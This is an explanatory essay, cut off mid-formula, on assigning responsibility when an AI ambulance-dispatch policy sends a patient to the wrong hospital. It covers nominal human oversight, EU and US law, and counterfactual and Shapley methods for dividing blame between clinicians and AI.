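It can be difficult to tell a crumple zone from a negligent operator, as a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows. An Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed, and prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have taken over and avoided the crash. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that Uber had chosen to test features on a public road before they were safe, and that Arizona's authorities had allowed such tests to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the authorities also deserve some blame, at least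 at first sight, and owe the victim's relatives an explanation of their choices.

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that requiring an operator is too weak a safeguard because operators often have little time and incomplete information, and people tend to accept what an automated system proposes. The duty officer faces all three problems. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes a similar point about systems that act faster and on a larger scale than any person can follow.

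Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his view that such requirements rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also thinks they create a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. If Green is right, nominal oversight can make the patient's death more likely, because a board with doubts about the reward might approve the policy on the grounds that an officer will be watching. The officer's presence would also draw attention away from the board's decision after the patient dies.

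Wilson and colleagues' term "humanwashing" is modelled on greenwashing, the practice of making a product look more environmentally friendly than it is. They object mainly to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, a control loop is a circuit in which sensor readings go to a controller and its instructions go back to the machine. But a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" is only giving you information, so the phrase can suggest that a person has control when they merely receive updates. Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems don't have a loop in the robotic sense, because the decision doesn't routinely return to the sources of the information.

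Ambulance dispatch is a partial exception because the crew can report back during the drive and a dispatcher can redirect them. *Humanwashing* is a short position paper with no experiment, and its main evidence that people add little is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. That meta-analysis found that people did improve results on tasks where they were better than the AI. So *Humanwashing* doesn't show that a human check is useless, and Wilson and colleagues don't claim that it is. They want anyone who advertises a check to specify who the person is, what she can see, when she can intervene and whether it makes any difference, and the duty officer does badly on the last three.

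The paramedic in the ambulance would do much better, and she is the best argument for keeping a person involved. Suppose she notices ten minutes into the drive that the patient is fading. Even if the crew had to drive back to the scene first, they would reach the nearer hospital 32 minutes after setting off, well before he died at 45 minutes. She has information that the policy lacks and time to think, and her check delays nobody. If the service gives her the authority to divert and she doesn't use it, it is also fair to ask her why afterwards.

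The paramedic may divert patients who would have been fine, or take a bed that the policy was about to give to someone else. The service should count these mistakes as it counts any other reviewer's, and the dispatch screen should show her which nearby beds are free. These are ordinary problems with a real check, whereas the duty officer could not have saved the patient however diligent she was.

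### How people divide the blame

The public doesn't necessarily assign blame fairly. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described hypothetical fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car, and asked people how much each was to blame. If only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had, people blamed the human more. People may react differently to a real death, and the finding may not apply to ambulance services. But if it does, the public will blame a policy less for an error that a duty officer also missed than for one it made on its own.

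People may also be slow to take over decisions that they think are theirs. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 people, nearly all under 35, search a simulated burning office building, first with one firefighting robot and then with another. When a difficult choice came up, the robot estimated how morally sensitive it was on a scale from 0 to 6. The cautious robot handed the choice to the person if the estimate was above 3.5, and the more autonomous one did so above 5.0. Otherwise the robot kept the choice. Participants could always take a decision back or return it to the robot.

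The estimates came from formulas that the researchers had fitted to 54 people's ratings of situations developed with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a critically injured person, the formula was

6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes until the building may collapse) − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety limit) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the source of the fire)

With 50 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, the estimate is 6.47 − 2.5 = 3.97. The cautious robot would hand over this decision, and the more autonomous one would make it.

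In the experiment, the cautious robot handed over 71% of decisions and the more autonomous robot handed over 19%. Participants had more moral trust in the cautious robot and overrode its allocations less often. The researchers had calculated from the ratings that people become uncomfortable with a machine deciding at a sensitivity of about 4.2. The more autonomous robot kept decisions up to 5.0, so by this standard participants should have taken over those between 4.2 and 5.0. On average, they took over only 27% of them.

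Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference between the two robots. A supervisor might likewise not realize how much a policy is deciding without her. Of the 38 who noticed, 22 preferred the cautious robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. The results on trust and overriding also support this, but the 22 who preferred the cautious robot are fewer than a third of all participants.

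It isn't clear that leaving decisions to the robot was a mistake. The limit of 4.2 is based on people's comfort rather than the outcomes of decisions, and participants rescued at least 82% of the victims whichever robot they worked with. Verhagen and colleagues also didn't ask outsiders whom they would blame if someone died. They cite an earlier finding that people blame machines less when the machines have more autonomy, which seems at odds with their own result on moral trust. They suggest that the opportunity to intervene may explain the difference.

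Some participants saw how much each factor had contributed to the robot's estimate, some saw the possible consequences of each option, and some saw neither. Those who saw the consequences took over more often, particularly when the more autonomous robot kept a sensitive decision. A service could apply this to the patient in the ambulance by having a screen warn that the drive leaves ten minutes to spare and that he will die on the way if he deteriorates faster than expected. That warning would probably be more likely to make someone step in than a chart of how the policy weighed his needs.

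### Settling the duties before launch

A service can avoid much of this argument after a death by assigning the duties beforehand. Each duty should go to a named person or body with the information and authority to carry it out, because anyone given a duty without that power becomes another crumple zone. The supplier can advise on all the duties, but they should stay with the service. It makes sense for different people to approve and monitor the policy, since someone who approved it has a reason not to find fault with it. In London in 1992, the board and the health authority relied mainly on assurances from the people running the project.

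There is also a case for letting outsiders help decide how the service may use the policy. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) simulates an organisation that uses reinforcement learning to distribute goods, such as solar panels, to people who can refuse them if they stop trusting the organisation. An externally set quota for how many people the organisation had to serve improved fairness and trust in some cases, although the organisation did worse by its own measure. This is weak evidence about ambulance allocation, because few seriously injured people would refuse an ambulance.

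The conversation with the family is the hardest duty if nobody has prepared for it. The person who meets them should be able to explain that the policy chose the distant hospital because that hospital had everything he needed, that the policy had learned to allow for an hour when he had less, and that the service had decided to let it act without review. She should also be able to say who made that decision and on what evidence. The contract with the supplier has to allow her to disclose all this. If the service can't fully explain a choice the network made, she should be free to say so.

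The table gives one possible division for an ambulance service.

| Duty | Who holds it | What they need | What it could have changed for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the reward | The board, after hearing from clinicians, engineers and the public | Worked cases in plain language, including near ties | Someone asks what happens if he has less than an hour |
| Define permitted use | The medical director, with an outside body's agreement | The conditions covered in testing, and the known weaknesses | Drives close to the survival limit go to a commander |
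| Approve launch | The chief executive, by name | Independent results with and without review, and the freedom to refuse | The reason for dropping review is on record before he dies |
| Monitor | A safety lead who took no part in the approval | Deaths during transport, by destination and length of drive | Earlier deaths on long drives prompt a change |
| Stop the system or override a choice | The shift commander for the whole policy, the paramedic for her own patient | Authority to act without asking, and a rehearsed alternative | The paramedic diverts to the nearer hospital |
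| Explain a death to the family | A senior clinician employed by the service | The decision record, access to everyone above and permission to disclose | His family learns what happened from someone who understands it |

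## Legal duties and liability

Some of the duties in that table are also legal duties. In the European Union, data-protection law already restricts decisions made without human involvement. New rules on defective software cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the main rules for emergency dispatch start a year later. The United States has no general AI statute, so emergency services there have to look at federal rules on medical devices and at state negligence law, which gives them substantial protection.

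### Emergency dispatch under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses and imposes heavy duties on a longer list of "high-risk" ones. Point 5(d) of its Annex III puts emergency software on that list if it evaluates and classifies calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, decides who gets help first, or triages emergency patients. Such systems remain legal, as the European Emergency Number Association notes in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*.

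Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether software is high-risk depends on what it is for, even if a person stays in charge and checks its output. One of the Commission's examples is a program that listens to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify them. This closely resembles the Copenhagen cardiac arrest system, whose alerts dispatchers were free to ignore.

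The Act exempts software that performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission's example is a display that shows the on-scene commander each casualty's location and body temperature, without ranking the casualties. A dashboard that only showed bed counts would probably be exempt too, but not one that also suggested a hospital for each patient.

Point 5(d) doesn't mention the choice of hospital, and the draft guidelines don't settle whether it is covered. Under the guidelines, part of the point covers AI that "dispatches" triage systems, which makes little sense because a triage system can't be sent out. The examples are more helpful, and include a program that decides the order in which an emergency department sees its patients. A policy that chooses which casualty a crew collects and where the crew takes him is very similar, so a service should assume that the policy is high-risk.

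Even a policy that only moves idle ambulances may be on the high-risk list. The Commission counts software for positioning wildfire crews as high-risk if it sends them out automatically or clearly recommends where they should go. It exempts software that only interprets weather risks beforehand, provided that analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the result. That exemption is hard to claim for an ambulance policy if nobody confirms the waiting positions it chooses.

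The Commission published this non-binding draft on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the final version was due by the end of the year.

### Whether Article 14 lets a policy act alone

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the changes made up to July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

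- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The oversight measures in Article 14 don't require a person to approve each decision beforehand. The article does require confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 14 has no such rule for ambulances, so it seems to allow a policy to assign patients without case-by-case approval, as long as someone is monitoring it and can override and stop it.

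On a stricter reading, if overseers must be able to reverse the output "in any particular situation", they arguably need to learn of a bad assignment while there is still time to change it. A paramedic with authority to divert would help to meet this standard, but the duty officer with six clocks running at once might not, even though she nominally reviews every decision. No court has settled the question for dispatch, because the article doesn't yet apply to it.

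The aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A service that found in tests that approval caused more deaths than it prevented could argue that an approval step would defeat this aim. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a policy could reduce total deaths while treating one group of patients unfairly. A regulator would presumably also ask who ran the tests.

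### What the supplier and the service must do

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. An ambulance service that buys a policy is the deployer, and one that trains its own is both provider and deployer. A service can also become the provider of a system it bought by substantially modifying it, and retraining the policy with different reward weights might well count as a substantial modification.

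The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for gaps and biases, and test the system for accuracy and robustness. It must also write technical documentation and instructions, build in automatic logging, and complete a conformity assessment before the system goes into use. After that, the provider must keep collecting data on the system's performance. For an allocation policy, the instructions should cover known weaknesses, such as a reward without a safety margin on survival times.

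According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the emergency service, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider therefore has a lot of influence over whether the policy may act alone. If the instructions require a commander to approve each choice of hospital, a service that drops that step breaches Article 26, however good its own test results are.

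The service must also make sure that the data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the policy presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the policy and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must tell patients that they are subject to a high-risk system, which is difficult when a patient is unconscious. A public authority must also register its use of the system and may not use one that is not in the EU's database.

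Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a system of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six parts of the assessment: how the service will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the service will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page extends the reasoning to private companies that provide public services such as healthcare, so the duty still applies when ambulance services are contracted out.

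For a policy that minimizes average response time, the assessment would have to identify the people in remote districts who might wait longer. The service then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The service doesn't need the authority's approval, so the assessment mainly makes it record the trade-off before anyone is harmed.

### When these rules start

The high-risk rules were originally due to cover Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

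The new date is fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another delay if the remaining standards are late. Triage software that is also a medical device may come under a separate part of the Act, whose rules apply from 2 August 2028.

Timing could matter to a service choosing a supplier. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until 2 August 2030. A public ambulance service that buys a policy in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for more than two years before the high-risk duties apply, though that would be a poor reason to leave a known fault uncorrected.

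### Decisions made solely by a machine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a bigger obstacle to AI-only allocation, and it already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Sending a burned patient to a particular hospital surely has such an effect. The article probably doesn't cover deciding where an idle ambulance waits, because that is not a decision about an identifiable person.

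As an exception, a solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Because a severity code is health data, Article 22 also requires suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

An unconscious patient can't consent to a solely automated decision. The GDPR permits the use of health data to protect the life of someone who can't consent, but this is not a ground for a solely automated decision under Article 22. In practice, a service that wants a policy to choose hospitals without human involvement therefore needs a law that authorises it. Complying with Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't remove this need, because the GDPR still applies.

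Adding a person to the process solves the problem only if that person has real influence. European data-protection authorities advise that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it in deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, the service's decisions may count as solely automated if a commander accepts nearly every proposal within seconds, and almost certainly do if they rest on the duty officer's "no objection".

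### Compensation for defective software

If a patient dies because of a fault in the policy, the family may have a claim against the policy's manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Manufacturers must compensate for death or injury caused by their defective products, even if nobody was careless. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI that runs on the supplier's own servers.

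The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Member states had until the same date to put the new rules into national law, and a victim's family sues under that national law. In a country that missed the deadline, the family generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

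A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The family has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. This would be very hard with a neural network, so the directive lets the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

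A further presumption applies to technically complex products. If the family would face excessive difficulty proving its case even after disclosure, it need only show that a defect, or the defect's link with the death, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. From December 2027, a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could also help the family, so the supplier's compliance file may become evidence against the supplier.

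The family usually has three years to sue, starting when it knew or should have known about the harm, the defect and who was liable. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A service that deletes its logs after six months could destroy the best evidence of what the policy did, including evidence in its own favour.

The directive concerns whoever makes the software, rather than the ambulance service that uses it. A service that develops software for its own use meets the definition of a manufacturer. But the directive covers products supplied or used in a commercial activity, so a free public ambulance service may fall outside it.

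Negligence claims against the service still depend on each country's own law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year.

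### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that is a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information.
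3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets her review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

A policy that acts alone fails the last two, because no professional receives a recommendation. It is a device only if it is also intended for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A program that sends the nearest free ambulance mainly handles logistics, while one that reads severity codes and decides which patients go to a trauma centre is much closer to treatment.

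The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The 2022 version placed software for time-critical decisions outside the exclusion, on the grounds that a hurried user can't properly consider other information. Under the revised guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against programs that give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the programs meet the other conditions. This might cover a program that recommends the region's only burns unit for a burned patient.

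Law firms disagree about how far urgent use still makes software a regulated device. The fourth condition is in the statute, so the FDA can't change it by guidance, and it seems to settle at least the extreme cases. A commander with 20 seconds per patient can hardly review the basis for a recommendation. She probably can if she has four minutes while the crew loads the ambulance and the screen shows the free beds and travel times behind the recommendation. A supplier that wants to rely on the exclusion should therefore test whether commanders review the basis during a busy incident, and it can ask the FDA for its view before selling the software.

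### Negligence and immunity

A claim for negligence generally requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. Courts have been cautious about finding a duty of care when an emergency service has to choose between patients. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held the London Ambulance Service liable to a woman with asthma who stopped breathing after an ambulance took 40 minutes to arrive without good reason. The service had accepted the call and had an ambulance available. The court indicated that the outcome might have been different if the case had involved conflicting priorities or scarce resources, as allocation after a train crash does.

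In the United States, a city often owes no duty to a particular caller unless it has created a special relationship with that caller. New York courts found such a relationship in *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983). A woman called 911 because someone was breaking into her home, and the call-taker told her help was coming right away. He had written down the wrong house number and sent police to the wrong municipality, and she was stabbed to death. The courts upheld an award of $800,000, partly because she had relied on his assurance. An automatic message that an ambulance will arrive in eight minutes could conceivably create a special relationship too.

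Many states also protect emergency workers by statute. California law, for example, generally shields public rescue personnel and their employers from liability unless they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence, which is conduct far worse than an ordinary mistake. It would usually protect a commander who misread a bed count under pressure, but might not protect someone who ignored repeated warnings that the counts were false.

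Governments often have immunity for discretionary policy choices as well. A board makes such a choice when it decides how many deaths among severe patients count as much as one death among critical patients, and arguably also when it removes human review. Immunity is less likely to cover a failure to follow the service's own rules, such as a rule to switch the learned policy off when it reaches an agreed limit. These protections belong to the service and its staff, and a private software supplier usually can't claim them.

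A claim can fail for lack of proof of causation even if the mistake is obvious. In an invented example, a patient has a 60% chance of survival at the trauma centre and 35% at the general hospital. Of 100 such patients sent to the general hospital, 65 die, and 25 of those would have lived at the trauma centre. So the chance that the wrong hospital caused a given death is 25/65, or 38%. Courts that require proof that the mistake more likely than not caused the death would reject all 65 claims. Some US states instead allow compensation for the lost chance of survival.

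### How jurors treat people who used AI

If immunity doesn't end the case, a jury may have to decide whether someone acted reasonably. No experiment seems to have tested how jurors judge ambulance commanders, but two have tested how they judge doctors.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor choosing a drug dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had followed or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for giving the standard dose if the AI had recommended it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose, and giving the standard one instead, offered no similar protection.

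A later experiment tested how jurors compare a doctor's reading of a scan with an AI's. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with about 73% when an AI had spotted the bleed and 50% when the AI had missed it too. The difference between 50% and 56% could easily be chance.

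Both percentages fell when participants learned how often the AI made mistakes. The 73% fell to about 49% when they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. When the AI had also found nothing, the 50% fell to about 34% once they learned that it was wrong in only 1% of such cases. A service that expects to defend its commanders' overrides should therefore keep reliable figures on the policy's errors.

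These results give a commander a reason to accept proposals that she thinks are slightly wrong. Suppose jurors would treat her like the radiologist, blaming her 73% of the time if harm follows an override and 50% of the time if it follows an acceptance. The program proposes a hospital with a 10% risk of serious harm, and she knows of one with an 8% risk. If she accepts, the chance that jurors blame her is 0.10 × 0.50 = 5.0%. If she overrides, it is 0.08 × 0.73 = 5.8%. Accepting is legally safer for her but worse for the patient, and it remains legally safer unless the risk at her alternative is below about 6.8%.

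The example is only illustrative, because participants read short descriptions, didn't deliberate as a jury does, and heard nothing about immunity. A radiologist who rejects a correct AI finding has also made a clearer mistake than a commander who picks the slightly worse of two hospitals. But if the effect is similar in dispatch, reviewers would correct a smaller share of the policy's mistakes, and correcting those mistakes is the main reason for having reviewers.

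### One wrong hospital under both systems

The case of Patient 7, who was sent to a general hospital without a burns unit, can show how these rules combine. Suppose that a private supplier put the policy on the market in 2029, when all the EU rules described above applied to new systems. Suppose also that the patient's record correctly listed his burns and that he dies in 2030.

First, suppose the commander approved the assignment. In an EU country, the patient's family can sue the supplier for a defective product, and a policy that ignores a recorded need for a burns centre looks defective. The commander's approval doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the family, because under the EU Product Liability Directive a manufacturer remains fully liable even when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The supplier may then try to recover part of the money from the ambulance service. The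 family may also have a negligence claim against the service under national law.

Her approval matters more for the other EU rules. If she had the burns record in front of her and time to read it, the decision wasn't solely automated, and the service has some evidence of effective oversight. If she had only ten seconds to decide, the service may have breached both Article 22 of the GDPR and its duty to support its overseers.

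In the United States, the family would probably sue the commander and the service first. If state law protects them from claims for ordinary negligence, her hurried approval is unlikely to be enough to make them liable. The supplier usually can't rely on that immunity, but it can argue that she made the final decision. A product liability claim against the supplier would also depend on the state, because American courts disagree about whether software is a product.

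If nobody reviewed the assignment, the claim against the supplier in the EU is much the same, but there is no commander to share the cost. The service is in a worse position unless a law authorised the policy to decide alone. Without such a law, the decision breached Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows both fines and claims for damage caused by a breach. If the supplier's instructions required approval, the service also breached Article 26 of the AI Act, and the supplier could argue that the service had used its product in an unintended way. That argument would be weaker if the supplier knew that busy services tended to drop the approval step.

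In the United States, removing the commander shifts attention to the board that approved AI-only use. The board can claim immunity for a policy choice, so the family would need to find something more specific, such as a failure to act after the software misdirected earlier burned patients. The supplier can no longer blame a commander or claim that its software merely advised a professional. If the software was a medical device that lacked the FDA's authorisation, the agency could act against the supplier. The family couldn't sue under the federal device law, though some state courts would let it use the violation as evidence of negligence.

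## Investigating a bad outcome

Patient 7 has died of his burns at the general hospital, which has no burns unit. The commander remembers approving his assignment there but not what was on her screen, and the policy has made hundreds of other assignments since. An investigator can reconstruct the decision only if the service recorded it at the time.

### What the log has to contain

The entries in this table are invented.

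| Record | Entry for patient 7 | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy saw | Critical, needs a burns centre; no free burns beds at the trauma centre, last updated 08:40 | Whether the data or the policy was wrong |
| Its options and scores | General hospital 310, smaller hospitals 240 and 190, trauma centre ruled out as full | Whether the choice was close |
| Its version and reward | Version 3.2, with the weights approved in March | Whether engineers can rerun the decision |
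| What the commander saw | The proposal and the travel time, for 9 seconds | Whether she could have caught the mistake |
| What she did | Approved at 10:06, no override | Who made the final choice |
| What emerged later | A burns bed had been free since 09:15, but the message arrived at 10:31 | What the service didn't know at 10:06 |

The first two rows suggest that the main cause was probably a bed count that was 86 minutes old. Without them, an investigator might conclude that the policy ignores burns. The investigator would next ask why the policy treated the old count as current, and why the commander's screen didn't show its age.

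The log should record both when each fact became true and when the service received it. An investigator who knows only that a bed was free from 09:15 could wrongly conclude that the policy overlooked it. If the policy picks its actions at random according to probabilities, the log also needs those probabilities and the random draw, or a rerun may select a different hospital. The service should also keep records of uneventful cases for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, because some of the methods below depend on how the commander usually behaves.

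*A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes a prototype, tried by more than 100 people, that keeps this kind of record. It tracks where each piece of information came from and which decisions relied on it, whether people or software made them, using the World Wide Web Consortium's standards for recording the history of data. A separate program monitors the records during an operation and alerts people when the situation changes. For patient 7, an alert at 10:31 that his assignment was based on a false bed count might have led to a transfer in time to help.

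### What would have happened otherwise

His family will also want to know whether he would have survived if he had been taken to the trauma centre. Investigators can't answer that from the log alone, because it records only what happened.

Investigators can approach such questions with a structural causal model, in which a fixed rule calculates each quantity from earlier ones plus a "noise" term. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out, such as traffic or a patient's constitution. If the rule for a drive to the trauma centre is 25 minutes plus noise, and one drive took 31 minutes, the noise was 6 minutes. To find out when the ambulance would have arrived if it had left ten minutes earlier, the investigator keeps those 6 minutes, changes the departure time and recalculates. Keeping the noise makes the answer apply to this drive rather than to drives in general.

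Estimating whether the patient would have survived under a different decision is harder, because the investigator can't work out the exact value of the model's noise from a death. The investigator has to draw many possible values that fit the record, rerun the model with each under the different decision, and count how often the patient lives.

The earlier lost-chance example, with survival rates of 35% at the general hospital and 60% at the trauma centre, gave a 38% chance that the wrong hospital caused a given death. This figure assumes that everyone who survives at the general hospital would also survive at the trauma centre. Even perfect survival statistics cannot confirm that, because no patient is treated at both.

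In this example, 35 of every 100 patients would survive at the general hospital and 60 would survive at the trauma centre. If everyone who would survive at the general hospital would also survive at the trauma centre, the trauma centre would have saved 25 of the 65 who died at the general hospital, or 38%. If survival at one hospital is independent of survival at the other, it would have saved 60% of them. If the two hospitals save different patients as far as possible, it would have saved 60 of them, or 92%. All three answers fit the same survival rates, but a court that asks whether the mistake more likely than not caused the death would reject the family's claim at 38% and accept it at 60% or 92%.

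### The simulated sepsis case

When a patient's treatment involves many decisions, changing one can change later ones. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for tracing how the effect of one decision reaches the outcome. The paper tests the method on a simulated intensive care patient with sepsis. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician can override it. Treatment succeeds if the patient is still alive after 20 rounds or leaves intensive care earlier.

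In one case, the treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding.

The vasopressors would have changed the patient's condition and also what the AI and the clinician did afterwards. To separate these two effects, the method replays the case in a way that could not happen in reality. The patient is ventilated at step 10, as he actually was, but the AI and the clinician then act as they would have if he had been given vasopressors.

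| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they happened | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.820 |

Of the total effect, 0.374 (45.6%) runs through later decisions and 0.446 (54.4%) runs through the patient's condition.

This split depends on the order of the changes. If one instead changed the treatment first and left the later decisions as they were, the patient's condition might account for more or less than 0.446. In a test where software agents delivered objects on a grid, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the effect through later decisions alone and the effect through the environment alone did not add up to the total effect. An investigator who reports such a split should therefore say which change came first.

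The method can also show where the uncertainty comes from. In the sepsis case, knowing what the patient's condition would have been at step 13 would remove almost all the uncertainty about the 0.446. In a real investigation, that would be the question to put to independent doctors.

The 82% is itself an estimate from 100 sampled replays. Sampling error alone would put it between roughly 74% and 90%.

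To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume "noise monotonicity", which means that the possible results can be ranked so that a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked result, whatever the action. In the hospital example, with survival ranked above death, this assumption gives the 38%. Every decision process of the kind they study has a model that satisfies the assumption, so the observed data can't refute it.

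Repeating the sepsis experiments with five other rankings led to similar conclusions. This suggests that the conclusions don't depend heavily on the choice of ranking, but it is weak evidence for the assumption that all the rankings share. The results were also similar only on average over many cases, so a different ranking could still change the result for a single patient.

### Dividing the effect between clinician and AI

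The 0.374 comes from the later decisions of both the AI and the clinician, and their separate contributions may not add up to that total. Suppose the chance of success would be 0.200 if only the AI's later decisions changed and 0.140 if only the clinician's did. These figures are invented, but they fit the published results. They add up to 0.340, and the remaining 0.034 appears only when both sets of decisions change.

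The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among actors. Each actor's share is the amount it adds when the actors are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

| Order | The AI adds | The clinician adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0.200 | 0.374 − 0.200 = 0.174 |
| Clinician first | 0.374 − 0.140 = 0.234 | 0.140 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.217 | 0.157 |

The two shares now add up to 0.374. Only the Shapley value divides the effect in a way that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, an actor who changes nothing gets nothing, actors who contribute equally get equal shares, and an actor's share depends only on what that actor adds and never falls when that amount rises.

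Triantafyllou and colleagues also applied the method to 600 failed treatments, varying how far the clinician trusted the AI. As trust rose, the clinician's share of the later decisions fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. A single number sets this trust in the simulator, but an investigator would have to use past logs to estimate how a real commander would have responded to situations that never arose. The policy's responses are easier to determine because engineers can rerun the recorded version.

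The AI's 0.217 measures only how its later recommendations would have changed, not its share in the bad choice of ventilation. To assess the AI's recommendation at step 10, the investigator would have to change that recommendation and replay the case from there.

As Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) point out in *Agent-Specific Effects*, a different recommendation can look better only because it would have triggered a different response from the clinician. Suppose the policy had proposed sending patient 7 to a maternity clinic. The commander would surely have noticed, checked his record and perhaps phoned the burns unit. The absurd proposal might then appear to have saved his life, although the commander would deserve all the credit.

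An effect isn't smaller because it runs through other people's choices. In the grid test, a language model gave instructions to two software workers that carried them out. Changing the instruction to pick up a pink object had the same total effect as making the worker pick up a green one despite the instruction. The instruction's whole effect came through the worker's actions, because the language model couldn't move anything itself. Similarly, a policy that only proposes hospitals acts entirely through the commander and the crew, but a bad proposal can do just as much harm.

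### How much a supervisor contributes over time

An investigator may also ask whether the commander's approval usually made any difference. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's share in the final choices as

share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

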